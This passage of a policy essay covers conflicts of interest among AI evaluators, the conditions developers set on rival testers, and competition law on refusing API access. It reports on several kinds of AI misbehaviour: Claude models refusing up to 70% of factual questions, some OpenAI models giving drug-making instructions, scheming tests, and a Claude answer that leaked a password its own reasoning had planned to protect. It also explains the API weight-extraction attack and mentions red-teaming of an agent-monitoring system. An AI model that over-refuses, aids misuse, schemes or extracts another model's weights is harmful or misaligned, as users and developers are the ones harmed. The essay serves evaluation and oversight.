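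Letting companies leave quietly could distort the results even if METR reported honestly. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left after seeing a draft of its private assessment, the public would have read only about the other four and formed too favourable a view of the industry. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, but fewer companies might then agree to take part.

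METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller judgments, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because customers and regulators would want to know which company is the least safe.

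METR's critics are concerned about its ties to AI companies as well as its access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted, and he thinks METR would probably fail a similar test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar argument about the wider field, whose organisations share funders and board members and employ former AI company staff.

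One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's disclosures, where METR nevertheless answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. Readers learned about the talks because METR disclosed more than the standard required. They still had to decide how far to trust an evaluator with a possible job at stake, which METR could have avoided by taking that person off the project.

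Anthropic's more recent agreement gives METR more protection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company also aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to help fund embedded evaluators and keep them independent. Tech Policy Press published another plan, under which frontier companies would pay into a common fund for assessments. This would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. But if the companies also ran the fund, evaluators might become reluctant to offend any of them. Evaluators would also still need companies to give them access to their models.

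### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's undisclosed funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

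In January 2025, readers noticed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, apologised. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

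Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company can gain from seeing a test even if it never trains on the answers. It can learn which kinds of problem the test contains and look for similar practice material, or choose the version of its model that scores best. OpenAI's rivals had no such opportunity, so comparisons between o3 and their models were open to doubt even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly.

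Epoch said it was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier score was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems.

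Epoch could have accepted OpenAI's funding without ruining the benchmark if it had told contributors and readers about the funding from the start and kept a substantial share of the problems entirely to itself. But once it had signed a contract that required secrecy, it could no longer disclose the funding without OpenAI's permission. An evaluator should therefore secure the right to disclose a funder before accepting its money.

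### Responses, from mildest to most severe

Disclosing a conflict of interest is enough when readers can check the result for themselves. If a researcher who owns stock in Google tests a public OpenAI model and publishes the questions and scoring method, a sceptic can repeat the test. But disclosure does not protect secrets, because a tester who admits to working for a rival can still tell the rival what they saw.

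Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Few evaluators give such precise figures, but the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. The 32% would therefore exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding. A rule that also counted donors' shares would close this gap.

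If only one member of a group has a conflict of interest, recusal is usually enough. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest in it. In the university group from the first section, the student with an internship at a rival could stay away from confidential material while the others tested the model. Recusal works less well when the person with the conflict heads a small group, because colleagues may still want to please them.

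If the whole organisation has a conflict of interest, recusing one person won't help, but separating its staff may. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which limit what its employees can learn about each other's work. An evaluator with several clients could likewise keep each developer's information with a different team. This would protect the developers' secrets better than the evaluator's credibility, since the teams would still share a budget and a director.

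Waiting periods address conflicts of interest from jobs and contracts that have just ended or may soon begin. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that audit large platforms must not have provided related non-audit services to the platform in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. American accounting law makes some auditors wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. An AI evaluator could agree that nobody who works on an assessment will discuss a job with the developer until some months after the report is published.

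People who learn a developer's confidential information should wait to join a rival until that information is no longer useful. A release date stops being useful once the model is released, while a training method might help a rival for a year or more. Long waits will be hard for developers to enforce, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop people from changing employers. An evaluator can still move an employee to other work as soon as they begin talking to a rival about a job, so that what they know gradually goes out of date.

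A developer can reasonably refuse access when a rival controls the evaluator or can demand its unpublished findings, or when the evaluator won't disclose its ties. The refusal should cover only the access that creates the risk. An applicant who is too close to a rival to see source code may still be suitable for testing a public model. Testers with ties to the developer can often be given access because they can still find useful faults, but the developer shouldn't present their work as independent.

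### A worked case

A hypothetical nonprofit with 12 employees asks Anthropic for early access to a new model, including its full reasoning, to find out whether the model hides its mistakes. The nonprofit also sells a monitoring classifier, trained partly on Claude's outputs, that flags bad behaviour by AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation provides 15% of the nonprofit's budget.

Anthropic should first tell the nonprofit in writing whether the product breaches its terms, because its guidance on classifiers is ambiguous. If Anthropic leaves the question open, it could allege a breach after an unwelcome report, and nobody would know whether the report was the real reason for the allegation.

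The nonprofit's classifier creates a risk to secrets because the new model's reasoning would be excellent training data for the classifier's next version. Anthropic could ask the nonprofit to assign the testing to people who don't build the classifier and to keep the transcripts out of its training data. Those people should also not work on the classifier for a while afterwards. This period shouldn't end when the model is released, because Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning even after release.

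The nonprofit's findings need a different remedy. A company that sells monitoring gains customers when people hear that models misbehave, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If Anthropic bought the product, the nonprofit would also have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. In either case, the nonprofit should disclose the interest and publish enough of its method that others can repeat the test on the released model.

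The grant matters more if the foundation can influence the work. In its policy, Transluce treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, which is sensible because the foundation controls the company and owned about a quarter of it after its October 2025 restructuring. Anthropic should ask to see the grant agreement and check whether the foundation can choose the research topics, see results before publication or end the grant because of them. If it can do none of these, disclosure is enough. If the grant comes up for renewal during the test, the nonprofit could wait to apply until the report is published.

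With only twelve people, the nonprofit may be too small to keep these roles separate. If the engineer who built the classifier is the only one able to run the test, there would be no real separation, and Anthropic could reasonably withhold the full reasoning. It could still let the nonprofit test the model through the API once the model is public, and give early access to another evaluator.

Refusing the nonprofit altogether because of the grant would be hard to defend. OpenAI admitted Transluce to its own assessment pilot in 2026, although Transluce trains models, offers a product for analysing AI agents, and had received almost a third of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic's employees.

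## Admitting rivals and conflicted testers on conditions

A developer worried about what a tester might take away can limit what the tester sees, how they use the answers, or what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models under limits like these in the summer of 2025. They published the results together on 27 August, less than four weeks after the news that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's general access to Claude.

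### The joint evaluation of 2025

Each company ran its internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block a request before the model can answer. Neither company gave its rival a helpful-only version, so the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

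One of OpenAI's tests hid a password in the model's standing instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the standing instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and the answers they gave were still often wrong. OpenAI's two reasoning models refused less and made more false statements. In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to achieve a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 behaved best.

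Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises the results of Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. No model appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. These models powered ChatGPT at the time, so Anthropic had published an unflattering finding about its main competitor's product, and OpenAI linked to it.

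OpenAI could also read some of Claude's reasoning, which helped it explain failures. In one example, Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and included a plan to reveal nothing, but its answer revealed the password. A tester who saw only the answer might have concluded that the model had not detected the attempt. Anthropic has since restricted access to Claude's reasoning, so a rival repeating the exercise today would need a special arrangement to learn as much.

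The comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than the individual findings. In one test, OpenAI reused conversations that its red-teamers had developed by attacking particular models, mostly OpenAI's own, so Claude did well against attacks designed for other models' weaknesses. In a jailbreak test, Claude ranked behind o3 because OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes, and the two models were level once OpenAI allowed for those mistakes. OpenAI disclosed both problems. A less careful rival might not look hard for errors in its own favour, so the tested company should see its model's answers and grades before publication.

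The exercise also came too late to influence a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, and the tests didn't cover it. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, which suggests it learned little that was completely new. It did value some unfamiliar scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing, and outside confirmation of results it had seen only internally. The benefit was modest, but the companies gave up little to get it, since both were already selling access to these models.

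METR's Frontier Risk Report covered both companies in early 2026 without either having to show its internal models to the other, but it avoided side-by-side comparisons like these.

### How Google's researchers tested OpenAI's API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) revealed a serious weakness in OpenAI's API that let an ordinary customer recover part of a commercial model. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and one worked at OpenAI itself. The team also studied Google's own PaLM-2.

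The weakness comes from the last step of a language model's calculation:

$$z = Wh$$

Here *h* is the short internal list of numbers from which the model computes token probabilities, *W* is a table of weights with one row for each token, and *z* holds the tokens' scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Every *z* is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*. If *h* has 1,024 entries, any set of scores can be made by combining 1,024 sufficiently different sets. A researcher can therefore find the length of *h* by collecting sets of scores until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. With more work, the researcher can also recover *W*, apart from some mathematical ambiguity.

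For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered this whole layer from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, whose lists had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's lists and estimated that recovering its full layer would cost less than $2,000. The layer is only a small part of a model and is not enough to run a copy of ChatGPT. Still, OpenAI had kept these details private, and they could be extracted through its API.

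The researchers withheld the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. They also got OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

This was useful scrutiny of the API's security, though it didn't test whether the models behaved safely. It also gave Google's employees information a rival would want, and OpenAI could not make them forget it. OpenAI could accept that because knowing a model's internal width is of limited use on its own. A training method would be much more valuable to a rival, and deleting the files would do less to protect it.

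### The redactions in METR's assessment

When outsiders examine internal records, the developer may let them see almost everything but restrict what they publish. Anthropic asks its evaluators to publish reasoned conclusions about information that the company won't release.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research tested this arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

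Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions. Because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, METR added a table showing what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

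The right to disclose redactions matters because redactions vary in their effect. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what it had left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Without such statements, a reader couldn't tell a report missing a few details from one missing its main evidence.

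Redaction rights haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, after a review with access to non-public material, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

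Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the dropped check because METR disclosed it. An evaluator should therefore insist on the right to report refused requests and cancelled checks as well as redactions.

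### What readers could still learn

METR's main conclusion held up. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. On those estimates, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

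Readers can also see how uncertain the benchmark evidence is. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The benchmarks alone therefore don't establish that the pace doubled. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, so readers can't judge whether that evidence justified METR's estimate of about two.

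The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that outsiders couldn't have found from the public report alone. Brinsa recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

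### Whether a redacted report is enough

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. By Brinsa's account, he acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment far more than it would like.

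Before the redactions appeared, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had argued for publishing such evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to certify a company's claims, many of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators instead to produce evidence and publish as much as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions.

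Cotra expects companies to learn from each other's evidence, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for rivals to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Publication would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

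Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, and Anthropic redacted evidence to prevent this. Who is right depends on what competitors would learn. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents could help a rival improve its safety, while estimates of algorithmic progress might mainly speed up its development. Much of what Anthropic removed seems closer to those estimates, so Cotra's argument about competitors is weaker here. Her other points still hold, because outside scientists can't examine the evidence or judge how well METR interpreted it.

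METR could help readers by stating, for each important redaction, whether it agrees that the information would help a rival. It has seen the information and doesn't sell a competing model. But METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, so a developer should promise in advance not to penalise it for such statements.

The dispute reached the British Parliament in November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), giving the same reasons as McCandlish. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December,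 in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than a demand for publication. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so Anthropic's stated reason would apply only if the committee leaked or published the report. That risk is real, because a committee decides for itself what evidence to publish, and Anthropic would have less protection than under an agreement with METR. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting members read the report under supervision without keeping copies, or by having government specialists check METR's reasoning and report to the committee.

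Anthropic's policy proposals make a complete refusal awkward. White's letter mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. A regulator couldn't enforce such a limit without seeing how fast a company is progressing and how much of that speed comes from AI. METR based its answers to those questions partly on the redacted evidence.

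### The conditions compared

The conditions below protect different things, so a developer should choose among them according to what it fears losing.

| Condition | What it protects | What it costs scrutiny | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped account, with named staff and agreed tests | The model, against use in building products | Testers need permission to follow up a surprise | The rival has other accounts, or the developer vetoes awkward tests |
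| Ban on training with outputs | The answers' value as training data | Little, unless the study itself involves training a model | The developer can't see what happens to saved answers |
| Secure room or developer's computers | Files, full reasoning and internal records | Others can't repeat the work, and the developer may watch it | Testers remember what they read |
| Staff separation | Know-how, against use by product teams | The best-qualified people may have to stay out | The organisation is small or its teams share a manager |
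| Delayed publication | Release plans and flaws not yet fixed | Users go without a warning | The delay has no end date, or outlasts the model |
| Redaction with a public summary | Details useful to rivals or attackers | Readers must trust the evaluator | The main evidence disappears and the evaluator can't say so |

A rival testing a public model should get a scoped account. The developer needs only the topics, the likely number of requests and the names of the staff involved. It shouldn't demand the exact questions, because it could then prepare its model for them. It should also allow a small share of unplanned requests so that testers can immediately investigate anything odd they find.

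A ban on training with outputs places little burden on honest testers, but it depends on trust. The student model in s1 learned from just 1,000 chosen solutions, and no developer could reliably detect a rival's use of such a small set. The ban also needs careful wording. OpenAI used what it learned from Anthropic's tests to guide its own safety research, which is a good reason to hold such tests. A clause against using the answers as training data would still allow that, unlike one against using results to improve a competing model.

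Secure rooms are better suited to reviewing internal records than to ordinary API tests. As 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and a place to work. Working this way lowers the risk from an evaluator's security mistakes. In May 2026 attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, but records that never leave the developer's computers wouldn't have been at risk. However, the developer can see which files the testers open and may guess what they suspect before they finish. An agreement should keep access logs away from the staff whose work is under review, except when security staff are investigating a possible leak.

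Separating testers from the staff who build models is more awkward for a rival than for an independent evaluator. The people at OpenAI best able to test Claude for flattery are probably those who try to stop GPT from flattering users. Keeping them out would protect Anthropic's know-how but make the test worse and its lessons harder to use. A developer loses little by letting them take part in a test through the public API, but has much better reason to insist on separation if the testers will see training methods.

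When the problem is one person's bias, a lighter measure can work, such as review by a colleague without the conflict. A colleague reviewed the work of the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A reviewer can catch a lenient conclusion but is less likely to notice a question the conflicted person chose not to ask.

Delaying publication makes most sense when a finding would help attackers. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. The results described the system as it was up to 21 July, about three months earlier. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working systems, though METR hadn't verified this. A delay should therefore end on a fixed date, whether or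 not the developer says the flaws are fixed.

Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. AI developers replace their models so quickly that, with a much longer delay, users would be warned about a model they no longer use. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a six-month delay on a flaw found at Fable 5's launch would have ended after Fable 5 stopped being the company's newest model. If the flaw puts users in danger, the tester should be free to warn them at once, without the details an attacker would need.

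Redactions could also expire. An estimate of algorithmic progress that would help a rival in November 2026 may be of little use to the rival two years later, but historians, regulators and other evaluators could still use it to check METR's reasoning. The developer could extend a redaction if it persuaded someone outside the company that the information was still sensitive. None of the terms METR described in November included an expiry date.

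Conditions can also be so demanding that they amount to a refusal. The university group from the first section could easily accept a scoped account and a ban on training on the model's answers, since it only wants to test whether a public model helps people break into networks. It probably couldn't send its staff to a developer's office for eleven weeks, divide a small team in two and pay a lawyer to contest redactions. Those conditions are designed for someone reading the developer's training records, while this group only needs to send prompts.

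## What competition law allows a developer to refuse

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, lets most companies refuse to serve a rival without giving a reason. It mainly restrains companies with substantial market power and companies that agree with each other about whom to refuse. The legality of a refusal rarely depends on whether the excluded customer wanted to check the developer's claims.

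### The American rule

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids companies from monopolising a market or trying to. Having a monopoly is legal, but gaining or keeping one by improperly shutting out rivals isn't. By default, a firm can lawfully refuse to deal with rivals as long as it decides alone, according to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022).

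In the best-known exception, one company owned three of the four mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had offered a joint ski ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company then cancelled the joint ticket and refused to sell Highlands its daily tickets, even at the full retail price. One of the company's officials said, "We will not support our competition." In a survey of skiers, 53.7% said they wanted to ski at Highlands but wouldn't.

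A jury found for Highlands, and in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The justices thought the jury could reasonably have concluded that the company gave up ticket sales to weaken a smaller competitor. The company also claimed that nobody could properly monitor how skiers used a joint ticket, but this excuse failed because the company monitored its own three-mountain ticket and took part in joint tickets at other resorts.

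In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court described its earlier *Aspen Skiing* decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A federal statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network in New York, and a law firm that bought its service from AT&T accused Verizon of neglecting rivals' orders. The court rejected the antitrust claim because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so the court could not infer a motive from its reluctance, and because Verizon did not sell the public the parts of the network that rivals wanted.

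The justices also said they are cautious about forced sharing because it can discourage both the monopolist and the rival from investing, and because it leaves judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly. Making competitors negotiate may also help them collude. The court noted that it had never recognised the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which some lower courts had ordered monopolists to share things that rivals couldn't do without.

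### The European rule

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. The strict test for when a refusal is an abuse comes from the European Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Oscar Bronner*. Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national circulation. A rival publisher, Mediaprint, had 46.8% and ran the only nationwide home-delivery service. Bronner wanted to pay Mediaprint to deliver *Der Standard* too.

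A refusal of this sort is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for the service, it has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable. The European Court of Justice took "indispensable" to mean that no actual or potential substitute exists. Bronner could distribute its newspaper by post and through shops, so its claim failed. It had argued that its own delivery service would lose money with so few subscribers, but the court did not think this was enough to make the existing service indispensable.

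The European Court of Justice limited the *Bronner* test in February 2025. The energy company Enel had asked Google to make its app for finding car-charging stations work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that a platform need not be indispensable for a refusal to be abusive if its owner built it for outsiders to use as well. The refusal can be abusive if access would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app survives without it. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) highlights the court's reasoning that a company which already admits some outsiders doesn't fundamentally change its business by admitting more. The owner can still refuse if access would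 compromise the platform's security or integrity.

The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines in September that follow this distinction. The strict test applies only to things that a dominant company developed solely for its own use, and a looser test applies to everything else. The Commission's examples of possible abuse under the looser test are setting unfair or unclear terms and cutting off existing customers who compete with the dominant company, even though they follow normal commercial practice and place ordinary orders. The guidelines took effect 30 days after their official publication on 9 September, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

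### Applying the rules to API access

A rival that sued over losing access to Claude or GPT would first have to prove that the developer had market power, which would be hard. American courts seldom find a monopoly where a company has less than half the market, and European courts usually presume dominance only at about that level. When Windsurf lost most of its supply of Claude, it could still offer its users Google's Gemini, and a customer's ability to switch like that is good evidence against a monopoly. The rival could argue for a narrower market, such as models good enough for professional programming, but it would also have to show that the developer's lead was likely to last.

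| Element | United States | European Union | A developer that refuses API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | A monopoly, or a dangerous probability of gaining one | A dominant position | Hard to prove while several companies sell strong models |
| Indispensability | The Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine | Required only for things built solely for the owner's use | Probably not required for a public API |
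| Earlier dealing | Important evidence of motive | Cutting off an ordinary customer may be an abuse | Present for Windsurf and OpenAI |
| Justification | A valid business reason | Objective necessity, or benefits to consumers that outweigh the harm | Strongest with evidence of copying |

The other elements are less favorable to developers. Anthropic sold API access to the public, and it had supplied both Windsurf and OpenAI before it stopped. Those facts resemble *Aspen Skiing* more than *Trinko*. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, says in its general guidance that a monopolist needs a legitimate business reason to stop selling to a competitor or to refuse it something that others can buy.

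Anthropic's remark that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away could also count against it. Anthropic meant this as a sign of good faith, but in *Aspen Skiing* the ski company's willingness to lose sales was evidence of a plan to harm a rival. Anthropic would have a better answer than the ski company did, because selling a million answers to a company that trains on them may cost the seller more in lost customers than it earns in fees, and preventing such copying is a recognised business reason.

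A court would test such a reason against the developer's other decisions, as the Aspen jury did. If Anthropic were dominant, it would have to explain why a rival's expected purchase of Windsurf justified a refusal when SpaceX's completed purchase of Cursor didn't. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI is easier to defend, because Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms. But a dominant developer couldn't make every refusal lawful by writing it into its terms, because a court or regulator could find those terms unfair.

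In Europe, a company can justify its conduct by showing that the conduct was objectively necessary or produced efficiencies that ultimately benefit consumers, according to the European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026). The law firm Freshfields advises companies to document such reasons from the outset. A developer that fears copying should record what it found in the usage logs before it closes an account, because a reason first given after a complaint will look like an excuse.

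European law probably also treats the API differently from the rest of a developer's systems. The developer built the API for outsiders, so a rival wouldn't need to prove that access was indispensable. An unreleased model, or the full reasoning that a developer keeps hidden, is much closer to something made for the developer's own use. A rival that demanded either would face the *Bronner* test, and would fail if it could build or buy a reasonable substitute.

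The competing-model clause is part of an agreement between the developer and its customer, so a plaintiff in the United States could also challenge it under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 doesn't require a monopoly, but courts weigh the harm and benefit of this kind of agreement, and a seller without much market power usually wins.

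### When developers act together

A joint refusal carries far more legal risk than a refusal by one firm. *Refusal to deal*, a chapter in an American handbook on antitrust, explains that a claim against a group boycott has to meet less exacting requirements than a claim against a single firm's refusal, and that the dispute is mainly about whether the companies conspired. The US Supreme Court noted in *Trinko* that joint action raises greater concerns and is easier to remedy, because a judge can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, even if none of the companies is dominant.

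Anthropic shares technical indicators of suspected distillation with other laboratories. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. Sending a rival laboratory a list of suspicious network addresses looks similar, but it isn't clear that the agencies would treat a customer who pays under a false name and trains on the model's answers as a cyberattacker.

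The risk rises sharply if the laboratories also agree on what to do with the list. If three of them promised to close the accounts of any company that one of them named, and the first company named was Moonshot, which competes with all three, that would look like a boycott. If each laboratory instead checked its own logs and reached its own decision, Moonshot would have a much weaker case even if all three closed its accounts in the same week, since similar conduct alone doesn't prove an agreement. A university group on such a list would find it just as hard to prove an agreement, and would probably know less about how the laboratories had used the list.

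The Aspen ticket also shows how competitors can cooperate more safely. In 1975 Colorado's attorney general sued both ski companies, alleging that their talks about the joint ticket had given them a forum for fixing prices. The settlement let them keep the ticket if each company set its own prices before negotiating. Laboratories could likewise set their prices and release dates separately before discussing those who copy their models, and leave both subjects out of that discussion.

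### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

In September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that sell them, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They say that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and they filed the complaint in a federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

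The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

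The subscribers will have to prove that the companies committed themselves to something, and agreeing with an essay in public isn't the same as promising to delay a product. If they can prove it, good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. It held that a court can't excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

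Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay. He asked the American government to mediate discussions between laboratories "or at least enable" them, and he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

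The experts' position seems right for most safety work. Laboratories can already publish dangerous findings and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, without agreeing to sell less or charge more. An agreement on how fast to release models is different, and companies may reasonably want the government's permission first. But a general waiver for "safety talks" could protect a joint decision to keep a smaller competitor out if the participants called it a safety measure. Congress could prevent that by excluding agreements about who may buy access.

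### What regulators have said

American, British and European regulators have discussed AI competition mostly in general terms. In July 2024 the FTC, the US Justice Department, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission issued a joint statement on the companies that make large AI models. They warned that a few firms might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that others need. The CMA's own principles, published in April 2024, include continuing access to key inputs and fair dealing. Neither document settles whether a developer may forbid customers to train competing models, and none of these regulators appears to have taken action against such a ban.

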